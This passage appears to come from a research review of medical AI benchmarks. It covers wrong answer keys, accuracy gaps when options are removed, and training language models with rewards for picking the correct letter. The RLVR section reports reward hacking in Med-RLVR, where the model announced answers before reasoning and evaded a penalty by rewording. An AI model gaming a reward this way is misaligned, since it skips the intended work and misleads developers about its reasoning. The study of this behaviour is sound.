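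Five wrong keys against 862 remaining questions is a rate of about 0.6%, much lower than the 2.9% in Google's study. A collection of hard questions should have a higher rate, since a wrong key makes good models more likely to miss a question and the question more likely to be included. Much of the difference is probably due to the reviewers, medical students who are still learning the material that the exams test and may hesitate to overrule an official answer on a question that most models got wrong.

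Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) had a practising physician read samples from four of the 30 medical benchmarks in *Medmarks*. The paper gives examples of flawed questions but no error rate. One MedQA question about a woman's nails refers to a missing photograph, and another begins by referring to a missing "summary above". A MedMCQA question about which blade angle suits a dental procedure has the options A, B, C and D with nothing after the letters. Another is about when doctors should use "Blockers", probably meaning beta-blockers.

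The physician also reviewed a question about a 63-year-old man with chest pain, low blood pressure and a fast, irregular pulse. The question refers to a missing heart tracing, and the physician judged it unanswerable without the tracing. But the pulse and blood pressure suggest a dangerous rhythm that needs an electric shock, so a well-prepared student might guess the keyed answer anyway. Cases like this may be why missing images explained so little of the leading models' remaining errors in the tests by Freyer and colleagues.

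Taveekitworachai and colleagues checked how often good answers are marked wrong because the key allows only one. They re-scored a model that gives ranked lists of answers to MedQA questions, allowing several answers that experts accepted. Only 43 of the 1,149 records originally marked wrong, just under 4%, contained a valid answer.

### Four reasons to reject a key

Doctors can reject a keyed answer for four different reasons, only one of which involves judgment. The audits mostly count all four together.

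Sometimes the key is simply wrong, perhaps because somebody mistyped a letter or misread a textbook. Any competent doctor who checks will see the mistake, and an editor can correct it. Pretesting, where it happens, should catch many of these errors. If the 2.9% rate also held for MedQA's 10,178 training questions, about 295 would have a wrong key, and a model trained on them would be rewarded for wrong answers. Having three doctors check that set at the pace of Google's study would take about 2,200 hours of their time. Warner and colleagues also offer MedMCQA's training set, which has almost 183,000 questions.

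A defective stem, such as one with a missing photograph or garbled wording, is also an editing problem. Doctors who answer such a question differently may be making different assumptions about what is missing or unclear, and would agree if they could see the photograph.

A key can also be correct only in a particular country or at a particular time. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening advice, lowered the recommended age for starting bowel cancer screening from 50 to 45. An older question about a healthy 46-year-old might have "no screening yet" as its key, which was correct at the time. A British doctor might reject an American key on screening because the English programme starts with a stool test posted to people's homes. Adding the country and year to the stem would prevent much of this disagreement, though somebody would have to keep checking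 the keys as guidance changed.

The last reason is real disagreement: competent doctors with the same facts and guidance still choose different answers. They may weigh the risks or interpret thin evidence differently. Correcting the key can't resolve this, and neither can adding facts to the stem until everyone agrees, because that changes the question.

The audits don't measure this last group well. Saab and colleagues separate out questions with missing information, but when a doctor stands by another answer, they count it as evidence of a wrong key, whether the key is mistaken, out of date or disputed. The 97 questions in *FindTheFlaws* could belong to any of the four groups, except that the team had already excluded questions with missing images. Shao and colleagues come closer because they have separate categories for wrong answers and too little context. But their remaining category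 combines outdated and irrelevant questions with those that "could be reasonably interpreted multiple ways", and the reviewers removed all of these. Cleaning a benchmark this way leaves fewer bad questions and probably fewer contested ones too.

A better audit would use doctors from the country where the exam is set and let them consult current guidance. It would show them the keyed answer and the reasons for it, then ask those who still rejected it to explain why. If they cited a guideline, the auditors could check it. If they accepted every fact and still preferred another option, the question may well reflect real disagreement among doctors.

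Doctors who accept the same answer may still disagree about the reasons for it. Another part of *FindTheFlaws* has 55 two-option questions on surgical medicine, adapted from a textbook. The main reviewer, a surgical resident, preferred the official answer every time, though for two questions an unlisted option would have been better. The resident and a UK general practitioner also read model-written arguments for both options and marked any sentences they considered false, misleading or illogical. For 479 of the 2,383 sentences (20%), one doctor objected and the other didn't. Some of those objections may be slips or differences in strictness, but none of them would appear in an answer key.

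### Disagreement over real patients

Google's voting method came from work on real patients. In *Evaluating AI Systems Under Uncertain Ground Truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists had each listed the diagnoses they thought possible. There was considerable uncertainty about the right diagnosis in a large part of the dataset. They found that the usual practice of merging the lists into one "true" label per case made a model look more accurate than the evidence justified.

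In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 US pathologists each read slides from 60 of 240 breast biopsy cases. Three experts had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case. The pathologists matched it on 75% of readings overall, including 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Before discussing the cases, all three experts had given the same diagnosis on only 75% of them.

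This sample was also deliberately hard, with more borderline cases than pathologists normally see. In a 2016 follow-up, Elmore and colleagues adjusted for the usual mix of cases among American women in their fifties and estimated that an expert panel would confirm about 92% of single readings. The gap between 92% and 75% came from choosing harder cases, much as the low rates in *FindTheFlaws* came partly from choosing questions that GPT-4 had missed.

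The pathologists were reading the kind of slide they see at work, while Google's primary care doctors were answering questions from other specialties, so the doctors' overlap of only 50% on MedQA doesn't show that exams are more contested than practice. A fair comparison would need the same specialists to answer exam questions and judge real cases from their own field.

In the biopsy results, pathologists seldom disagreed about clear cancers but often disagreed about atypia, where a small difference in reading can decide whether a woman gets monitoring or surgery. An exam on breast pathology could include many clear cancers and leave out most cases of atypia. A pathologist also only has to say what is on the slide. The woman and her surgeon still have to decide what to do about it, and two women with the same diagnosis may reasonably want different things.

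## How much of a medical exam score depends on seeing the options?

A language model taking MedQA chooses from four options, whereas a doctor seeing a new patient has no such list. Even when the answer key is correct, picking the right option doesn't show that the model would have reached the answer unaided. The format gap is the difference between a model's accuracy with the options and its accuracy on the same questions without them.

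Researchers measure how much the options contribute by testing the same model on altered versions of the exam. They can remove the options, so the model has to answer in its own words, or hide the question, so it sees only the options. They can also keep the question and change the options, usually by replacing the correct one with "none of the others". Most models score lower without the options, but estimates of the gap for the same model can differ by more than 20 points, depending on how the researchers asked the questions and graded the answers.

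### Removing the options

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) paired multiple-choice medical questions with free-response versions to make a set called FreeMedQA. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, all from 2024 or earlier. Without the options, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 22 points for people.

Newer models also lose accuracy when the options are removed. *From Small to Large* compares twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a question bank for US exam preparation. Their average accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. The gap ranged from 24 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 40 for MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google.

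Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models the facts of 1,035 cases over several turns of conversation and then asked for a diagnosis. The models were GPT-5-mini, two smaller general models and four medical ones. They averaged 76.9% when shown answer options and 57.0% without them. The largest drop, from 79.7% to 44.3%, was on a set of skin cases from public teaching materials.

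In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models and got a very different result. On MedQA, removing the options lowered GPT-5-mini's score only from 94.4% to 90.1% and left Llama-3.3-70B's at 83.1%. All six small models scored 7 to 15 points higher without the options.

Several models appear in more than one of these studies. The table compares the MedQA scores of two of them.

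| Model | Study | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Cocchieri and colleagues | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Fang and colleagues | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | *From Small to Large* | 85.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fang and colleagues | 85.8% | 58.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B scored about the same in all three studies when it saw the options, but its score without them ranged from 58% to 84%. Fang and colleagues used only 600 diagnostic cases from MedQA, but the other two studies used nearly the whole test set and their scores without options still differ by 22 points. The difference between the two formats therefore depends heavily on the study as well as on the model.

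### Other reasons for a gap

Several things besides test-taking tricks can produce the gap, so it does not measure how much of the score comes from those tricks.

Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A doctor may not think of a rare disease but still pick it out from a list. The human results from Singh and colleagues are the best available guide to the size of this effect. People scored 22 points lower without the options. If that is the normal effect of removing them, about 17 of the 39 points the models lost need another explanation. This estimate is rough because the size of the drop also depends on each group's starting score. The human drop also partly reflects test-taking skill, since people can eliminate options and guess when they see a list. The 2026 studies have no human group for comparison.

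Guessing opens a gap too. Suppose a model can produce the answer to a share $k$ of the questions. On the rest, it narrows the options to $m$, always including the key, and picks one at random. Its multiple-choice score is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

In *From Small to Large*, $k$ averaged 50.9%. Guessing blindly among four options on the remaining questions would raise that to about 63%, and always narrowing the options to two before guessing would raise it to about 75%. The models reached 82.3%, so the options helped them more than either strategy would have. Eliminating options can require medical knowledge. A candidate who rejects doxycycline for a pregnant woman is using such knowledge, though it may not be enough to choose a drug without a list.

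Some questions can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a lower baby molar, but many statements about that tooth are true. In *From Small to Large*, the models had to answer all the MedMCQA questions without options, including this one. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 select the questions that could stand alone and reword their final sentence. GPT-4.1 kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 from MedMCQA. Questions that need their options could therefore explain much of the 36-point gap on MedMCQA in *From Small to Large*, but very little of the 29-point gap on MedQA. Fang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only diagnosis questions. They found a 14-point gap on MedMCQA, though with different models.

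Free-text answers also need a grader, usually another language model, whose mistakes seem to raise scores more often than they lower them. Two resident physicians who reviewed a sample of answers for Fang and colleagues confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the grader had accepted, and found that it rarely missed a valid one. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's grades with medical experts' grades on 743 judgments of free-text answers. The experts accepted 220 answers and the model accepted 270. Correcting errors like these would lower free-text scores and widen the gap between them and multiple-choice scores.

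A grader can apply the key correctly and still be too strict, because the key may be only one of several acceptable answers. In the MedQA question about a pregnant woman with a bladder infection, a doctor who prefers an oral cephalosporin will probably choose nitrofurantoin because no oral cephalosporin is listed. Without the options, the same doctor writes down the cephalosporin and gets no credit. This part of the gap between scores with and without options comes from a real clinical choice that the list had hidden, so it would appear even if neither doctors nor models used shortcuts.

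In *From Small to Large*, the grader checked whether each answer matched the key. A veterinarian with clinical training reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. That supports the grader's reliability at matching, but it doesn't show that every rejected answer was medically wrong. Cocchieri and colleagues used a second model to judge whether answers that matched none of the options were still correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these verdicts and found 81% fully correct. But at most 10% of answers on any dataset went to this second model, so the extra check can't account for the whole 22-point difference in GPT-OSS-20B's scores.

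Models may also reason less when they have no options to discuss. In the cost table of *From Small to Large*, MedGemma 27B averaged about 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per question with options and 180 without, counting both the prompt and the response. Qwen 3.5 9B dropped from about 5,700 to 530. Longer prompts explain some of this difference, but the question and instructions would take up most of the 180 tokens, leaving little room for written reasoning. MedGemma 4B shows the same pattern, and these three models had the largest score gaps between formats in the study. Cocchieri and colleagues told models without a built-in reasoning mode to work step by step in both formats. In their tests, MedGemma 4B reached 73% on MedQA without options, compared with 43% in *From Small to Large*.

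### Hiding the question

Removing the options changes too much at once to isolate the effect of shortcuts on the score. Hiding the question stem and leaving the options isolates it better. If a model given only the four options picks the correct answer more often than the 25% expected from guessing, either the options contain clues or the model has memorized the item.

When Singh and colleagues masked the whole question stem, their three models' multiple-choice scores averaged 6.7 points above chance, and GPT-4o reached 37.3%. Free-response accuracy fell to nearly zero, as expected without a question. Cocchieri and colleagues ran the same kind of test on newer models. Given only the MedQA options, GPT-5-mini scored 44.1%, GPT-OSS-120B 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%.

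The pregnancy item lists five antibiotics. Doctors use one of them, nitrofurantoin, almost exclusively for bladder infections, and they generally avoid two of the others in pregnancy. A candidate who has seen many exams could guess both the question and the answer from the list alone.

*From Small to Large* includes a direct test of this ability. Each model saw only the options and had to write the question they came from. The best models recovered about a quarter of the questions. A language model reviewed 120 of the successful attempts and judged that 107 could have come from the options plus textbook knowledge. It found none with a distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. This suggests that the models inferred the questions more than they remembered them, although they had been instructed not to invent patient details, which made signs of memory harder to find.

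GPT-5-mini scores 44% without the stem and 94% with it, but clues in the options probably add much less than 44 points to its normal score. A candidate could get 44% by inferring the answer to one question in four and guessing blindly on the rest, and GPT-5-mini could probably answer many of those inferable questions from their stems anyway. In *From Small to Large*, models still averaged 81.0% with options on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, compared with 88.4% on those they could.

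### Replacing the key

Changing the options can test whether a model detects that the right answer is missing. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer to each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The team tested six models in the spring of 2025, all now old.

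| Model | Original questions | With the key replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, and the confidence interval for that drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

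A model that truly reasoned could still score lower on the altered questions, because they require an extra judgment. On the original question, the model only has to find the best option, while on the altered one it has to decide how good an answer needs to be and reject every remaining option as not good enough. Exam writers at NBME discourage "None of the above" in questions of judgment for much the same reason. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would keep its score because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, but that claim is too strong.

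The clinician didn't confirm "None of the other answers" as correct for the 32 questions that dropped out, presumably often because one of the remaining options was good enough.

Cocchieri and colleagues similarly replaced the correct answer with a "none" option in all 1,259 of their MedQA questions, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 72.4%. If about a third of those questions still had an acceptable option, a careful doctor might not do much better. MedGemma 4B's results are even clearer evidence that this test measures something besides medical knowledge. The model had answered 73% of the same questions correctly in its own words, but when the correct answer wasn't listed, it chose "none" on only 4.7% of them, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

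This reluctance also affects the consistency measures in *ReMedQA*. The benchmark has seven versions of each question, including the original, a free-response version, the "none" version, one without option letters and one in which the model must pick the three wrong options. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which its answer stays the same throughout, whether right or wrong.

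GPT-5-mini's ordinary score on MedQA is 94.4%, but its ReAcc is 65.9% and its ReCon is 68.2%. ReAcc is low partly because it can't be higher than the score on the hardest version, which was 72.4%. Without the "none" version, ReAcc rises to 81.9% and ReCon to 86.7%, so GPT-5-mini still changed its answer on about one question in eight when only the format changed.

Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models on Polish medical exams, combining several changes to the questions. They made some questions free-response and replaced the correct option in others. Where the original options were combinations such as "1 and 3", the model had to list every true statement itself and got no credit for a partly correct list. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish.

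Those figures don't isolate the effect of removing options. Listing the true statements is harder partly because there are more possible wrong answers. Four statements allow fifteen non-empty lists, compared with five options in the original exam.

### When the options mislead

Options can also draw a model towards a wrong answer, especially if the examiners chose good distractors. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven publicly available systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 difficult cases from real patients, nearly all with images. Six of the scenarios appeared both with and without options. Some of the distractors were wrong answers that systems had given in their own words.

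Seven systems were each judged on six scenarios, with and without options, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed in only one format, ten times without options and six times with them. The difference is weak evidence that options make hard cases harder, because six of the ten came from a single case about the neck. All seven systems passed that case in their own words, but only one passed it with options.

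The two formats also had different standards. A system had to choose the correct option by sound reasoning to pass a multiple-choice case, but only had to give an answer that would be acceptable care for the patient to pass a free-response case. Some verdicts might also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question twice, since Sharma and colleagues report that answers varied between runs.

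A wrong suggestion can similarly lower accuracy when there is no list of options. After the models in *ROUNDS* had given a diagnosis, Fang and colleagues offered them an incorrect one and asked them to reconsider. Average accuracy on the MedQA cases was 51.5% when the suggestion was said to come from neighbours with no medical training and 29.8% when it was said to come from experienced clinicians, although the models had no new evidence about the patient.

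### Do better models depend less on the options?

The 2026 studies differ on whether the gap between scores with and without options shrinks as models improve. In *From Small to Large*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest without options and had the smallest gap, at 24 points. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, had a gap of 33 points. But in *ReMedQA*, the small models scored higher without the options, while GPT-5-mini scored four points lower. On the MedQA cases in *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 19 points without options, while that of the weakest model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, fell by only 11, perhaps because it was lower to begin with.

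Even in *From Small to Large*, where the strongest model has a smaller gap, seeing the options helped it with a larger share of the questions it had missed. Without options, Llama 3.1 8B missed about 70% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna missed 34%. Showing the options reduced the number of misses by 47% for Llama and 70% for Luna. Luna's gap is smaller because it had fewer misses to correct.

On MedQA alone, Luna matched the answer key on 94.7% of questions with the options shown and 76.5% without them. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models that now lead on MedQA, so it is unclear how much a 97% score would drop without the options.

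## What does a reward for the right letter teach a model?

Rewarding language models for choosing the right letter on exam questions raises their scores on other multiple-choice medical exams, sometimes by more than 15 points. Part of the improvement seems to come from reasoning in writing before answering, which could also help with real patients. Another part comes from habits that are useful only when there are options to choose from. The reward depends only on the letter, so it reinforces both.

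### Six stages of training

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research released Med-RLVR in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The model went through the 10,178 MedQA training questions ten times. It had to put its reasoning in a marked thinking section and its letter in a marked answer section. Its only feedback was the reward of 1, 0 or −1 for its letter and format, and the training included no examples of good medical reasoning.

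For comparison, the team trained the same starting model on the same questions and answer letters using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. The two versions did about equally well on the MedQA test set, but Med-RLVR scored about 8 points higher on the health questions of MMLU-Pro, which neither version had trained on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the supervised version probably relied on shortcuts, while Med-RLVR had learned reasoning that carries over to new questions.

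The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The supervised version had learned to output a letter with no reasoning, so the 8 points may show only that reasoning in writing helps, however a model learns to do it. Zhang and colleagues call the MMLU-Pro test "out-of-distribution", but it is also multiple choice, so the model was doing the same task with new questions.

The team also read the model's outputs during training and divided them into six stages:

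1. At first the model ignored the format and gave short, loosely organised answers. Some of these already contained reasoning, so training did not have to create it from nothing.
2. The model then followed the format but became wordy, discussing the options one by one.
3. Its reasoning became more concise.
4. It began to announce the answer at the start of the thinking section and explain it afterwards. The thinking section became much shorter.
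5. It moved its step-by-step reasoning in front of the thinking section and left little more than the answer inside.
6. It put the reasoning back where it belonged, in a shorter form, but still used such shortcuts on some questions.

Zhang and colleagues call the fourth and fifth stages reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended work. Answering early isn't always a fault, since an experienced doctor may recognise shingles at a glance and give the reasons later. But a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the letter can't have helped to choose it.

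Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, but the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer. Taking points off for wrong letters slightly lowered accuracy and made the shortcut more common. The larger Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. The team had not seen this behaviour in mathematics or programming, and they suspect it arises because the prompt already contains the right answer among a few options.

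The model also never learned to check itself. When DeepSeek trained its models on mathematics, the models began to stop partway, question a step and try again. Zhang and colleagues found no such passages in their model's reasoning, which was also much shorter than is usual in mathematics or coding. They suggest that multiple-choice questions may demand less reasoning. The model's small size may also have contributed.

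One of their printed examples shows what the reward can miss. A 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and asthma has acute chest pain, and the question is which drug to add to aspirin. At the third stage, the model wrote that he needed clopidogrel and beta-blockers, then rejected propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice". The good reason to avoid it is that it can worsen his asthma, which the model never mentioned. At the sixth stage, the model gave as one reason for an antiplatelet drug that his heart was pumping out 58% of its blood with each beat, which is normal and no reason to give one. It then chose clopidogrel, which is almost certainly the keyed answer, and an output like this earns the full reward.

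### AlphaMed's exam results

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) applied the same idea to larger models a few months later. Its AlphaMed models started from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that could already follow instructions. The training set had 19,178 questions: all of MedQA's, plus about 9,000 from MedMCQA spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it ended with the right letter in a box and 0 if it didn't. Training took about one pass through the questions.

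The table shows accuracy before and after training. PubMedQA consists of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. The team used the medical questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| MedMCQA | 56.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |
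| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 77.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

The last four tests supplied no training questions, and the gains on them are substantial. On MedXpertQA, the larger AlphaMed beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both strong models at the time. Its score is still less than half of the 71% that the KMed team reports for the best model in 2026. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all six tests have a fixed set of answers. The next section covers AlphaMed's results in other formats.

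AlphaMed also allows a fairer comparison between rewards and supervised training. HuatuoGPT-o1, an earlier medical model, has an 8B version built on the same Llama model. It was trained first on reasoning written by a stronger model, then with a learned reward. It scores 3.6 points below AlphaMed on MedQA and 3.0 below on the medical part of MMLU-Pro. The two models differ in training data as well as method, but both reason, and the gap of only about 3 points between them suggests that much of Med-RLVR's 8-point lead came from reasoning in writing, which the model it was compared with could not do.

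To find out which questions helped, Liu and colleagues then had the 8B Llama model try each question five times and sorted the questions by how many tries were correct. Training only on questions Llama got right all five times was enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. Llama could already answer those questions, so the reward can't have taught it much new medicine. More likely, it taught the model to make better use of what it knew. Liu and colleagues worry that if training on easy questions is enough to score well on hard tests, the tests may not measure real reasoning.

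Llama failed all five tries on 4,393 of the 10,178 MedQA questions. When the team added the hardest questions to the training set, scores on MedXpertQA kept rising, but scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA fell from an earlier peak. Wrong or disputed answer keys might explain some of this fall, since doctors in Google's study disagreed more on the questions that Med-Gemini missed. Guessing may also have contributed, because a model can earn rewards by guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

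### How flawed reasoning earns a reward

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, give a simple model of such lucky rewards. They define a spurious reward as one that the model earns by choosing the key after flawed reasoning. Suppose that a question has $n$ options and the model's reasoning has gone wrong. With probability $\lambda$ it guesses blindly, and the guess hits the key one time in $n$. Otherwise it leans towards some option for a bad reason, and it ends up at the key with probability $s$. So

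$$\Pr(\text{key} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

The value of $s$ depends on the distractors. If they are obviously wrong, even a confused candidate will reject them and $s$ will be high. If they match common mistakes, a candidate who makes one of those mistakes will choose a distractor, and $s$ will be low.

To find the share of rewards that go to flawed reasoning, let $f$ be the share of answers with flawed reasoning, $h$ the probability just derived and $k$ the probability that sound reasoning reaches the key. Then

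$$\text{flawed share of rewards} = \frac{f h}{f h + (1-f)k}$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to five-option questions. Half of the answers rest on flawed reasoning, and half of those flawed ones end in blind guesses. Suppose also that $s$ is 0.6 and that sound reasoning reaches the key 95% of the time. Flawed reasoning then reaches the key with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5/5 = 0.4. The model is therefore rewarded for 200 answers with flawed reasoning and 475 with sound reasoning, so about 30% of rewards follow flawed reasoning. If stronger distractors lower $s$ to 0.2, the 200 falls to 100 and the share to about 17%.

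Training would still favour sound reasoning in both cases, because sound reasoning is rewarded 95% of the time and flawed reasoning at most 40%. But when flawed reasoning reaches the right letter, it gets exactly the same reinforcement as sound reasoning that does so on the same question.

### When sound reasoning misses the key

The 95% in this example assumes that each question has only one defensible answer, which is often untrue in medicine and law. Guo and colleagues attribute cases in which valid reasoning leads to another option mainly to "instruction-following failures or formatting errors", so they see no harm in giving those answers a zero. That is reasonable when only one answer is defensible, but when two are, a model can reason well and get a zero for choosing the other one.

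Suppose sound reasoning leads to the keyed answer 65% of the time and to a second defensible option 30% of the time, with formatting errors accounting for the other 5%. With $s$ kept at 0.6, flawed reasoning still earns 200 rewards per 1,000 answers, but sound reasoning now earns 325, so flawed reasoning's share of rewards rises to about 38%. The table adds a case with strong distractors.

| Question | Sound reasoning that earns a reward | Flawed reasoning that earns a reward | Flawed share of all rewards |
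|---|---|---|---|
| One defensible answer, weak distractors | 95% | 40% | 30% |
| One defensible answer, strong distractors | 95% | 20% | 17% |
| Two defensible answers, weak distractors | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| Two defensible answers, strong distractors | 65% | 20% | 24% |

On a question with two defensible answers, 35% of the soundly reasoned responses get no reward, and training makes their reasoning less likely whenever another response in the group matches the key. This would teach the model to avoid an option that many practitioners would choose. With weak distractors, the gap between how often sound and flawed reasoning are rewarded shrinks from 55 percentage points to 25. Training would still favor sound reasoning on average, but less than half as strongly.

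### What happens when the options change

Guo and colleagues tested how the number of options affects training. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by deleting distractors at random. They trained models on each version's training questions and tested them on each version's test questions.

Models generally did best when the test had close to the same number of options per question as the training. Training on two-option questions raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 81.9% to 86.1% on the two-option test, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% on the ten-option test. Training on ten-option versions of the same questions raised the two-option score to 83.8% and the ten-option score to 67.9%.

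The test questions and their correct answers were the same in both formats. If two-option training had mainly taught the model the subjects, the ten-option score should have risen by more than 0.3 points. Nearly all of the two-option gain came from a better fit to the format. Two-option training also made two smaller models choose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the correct answer was equally likely to be any of the ten letters.

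The quality of the distractors mattered too. In one MedQA question, a man becomes dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack, and a catheter measurement shows extra oxygen in the artery to his lungs. The correct answer is the murmur of a hole between the heart's two lower chambers. One strong distractor is the murmur of a leaking mitral valve, which can also follow a heart attack. A candidate who remembers only that heart attacks can damage valves will choose it, but the oxygen reading rules it out.

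The team measured a distractor's strength by how often a model picked it when answering incorrectly. They trained models on two-option questions that paired the correct answer with the strongest, the weakest or a random distractor, then tested them on ten-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% with the weakest distractors, 52.4% with random ones and 53.2% with the strongest. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%, in the same order. The weakest distractors clearly lowered scores, but choosing the strongest instead of a random one gained less than a percentage point.

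### Can better distractors rescue exam questions?

Some developers drop multiple-choice questions from training, or convert them to free text, because a model can reach the correct answer by guessing or elimination. Guo and colleagues argue that the wrong options, or distractors, are useful because experts write them to match common confusions, so a model that has to reject them learns to tell similar things apart. They propose keeping the format and improving the distractors. A model attempts each question, another model writes replacements for distractors that are never chosen, and a replacement stays if it attracts more wrong answers. This repeats for seven rounds.

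Better distractors reduced spurious rewards. A language model judged the reasoning in 200 pairs of responses, and people checked its verdicts. The spurious rate was 26% with the old distractors and 11% with the new ones, close to the fall from 20% to 10% of all answers in the worked example.

Compared with RLVR on the original MedQA questions, the method raises average scores on five medical tests by 1.7 points for Qwen2-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's introduction gives larger gains, 3.2 and 3.3 points, because it compares the method with models that had no RLVR. Guo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with three random seeds to show that the gains are stable. But in their table of these runs, the scores for ordinary RLVR are almost identical to those of the untrained models and don't match the ordinary RLVR scores in the main results. The repeated runs are therefore weak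 evidence of how much the new distractors add.

These gains look even more modest next to AlphaMed's. In tests by Guo and colleagues, ordinary RLVR raised Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA score from 59.1% to only 62.1%, and RLVR with the new distractors raised it to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed from the same model, kept the exam writers' distractors and reached 76.2%. AlphaMed's larger training set can't be the main reason, since one pilot run on only 1,200 questions gained 15.5 points on MedQA. Differences in how the teams ran the training evidently matter more than the distractors.

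Guo and colleagues found a similar gain in law. Qwen2.5-14B scored 61.7% on the law questions of MMLU-Pro before training, 68.3% after ordinary RLVR and 71.1% with new distractors, averaged over three runs. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the difference between the last two scores is roughly three questions.

The method is also risky for questions with more than one defensible answer, because it keeps distractors that attract many of the model's answers, as a second good answer would. The generating model is told to write incorrect options, and another check removes any that mean the same as the key. In 5,000 MedQA questions, this check caught 652 such options, including "Vitamin B1" where the key was thiamine. But its instructions are to reject an option only if it is completely identical in meaning to the key. For the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, fosfomycin or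 an oral cephalosporin would pass, because neither is nitrofurantoin. Either would probably attract many answers, including well-reasoned ones, and the method would then keep it as a strong distractor.

Guo and colleagues' argument is therefore a good one when a question has one right answer. On disputed questions, the same procedure could make the answer in the key harder to reach by sound reasoning, and this would count as an improvement on the strength measure.

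### Random errors and systematic keys

Even a well-built question can have a wrong key. Researchers have studied wrong labels in RLVR mostly in mathematics and programming, and random errors turn out to be fairly easy to tolerate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a checker that accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1$. If $R^*$ is the reward that an answer deserves, 1 or 0, the reward it gets on average is

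$$(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R^* + \rho_0$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that error-free grading would give, but right answers still earn more. A developer who knows the two error rates can correct for them.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result by comparing how often the checker accepts right answers with how often it accepts wrong ones. If the first rate is higher, noise mainly slows learning. If the second is higher, training makes wrong answers more and more common until they dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise matched this prediction.

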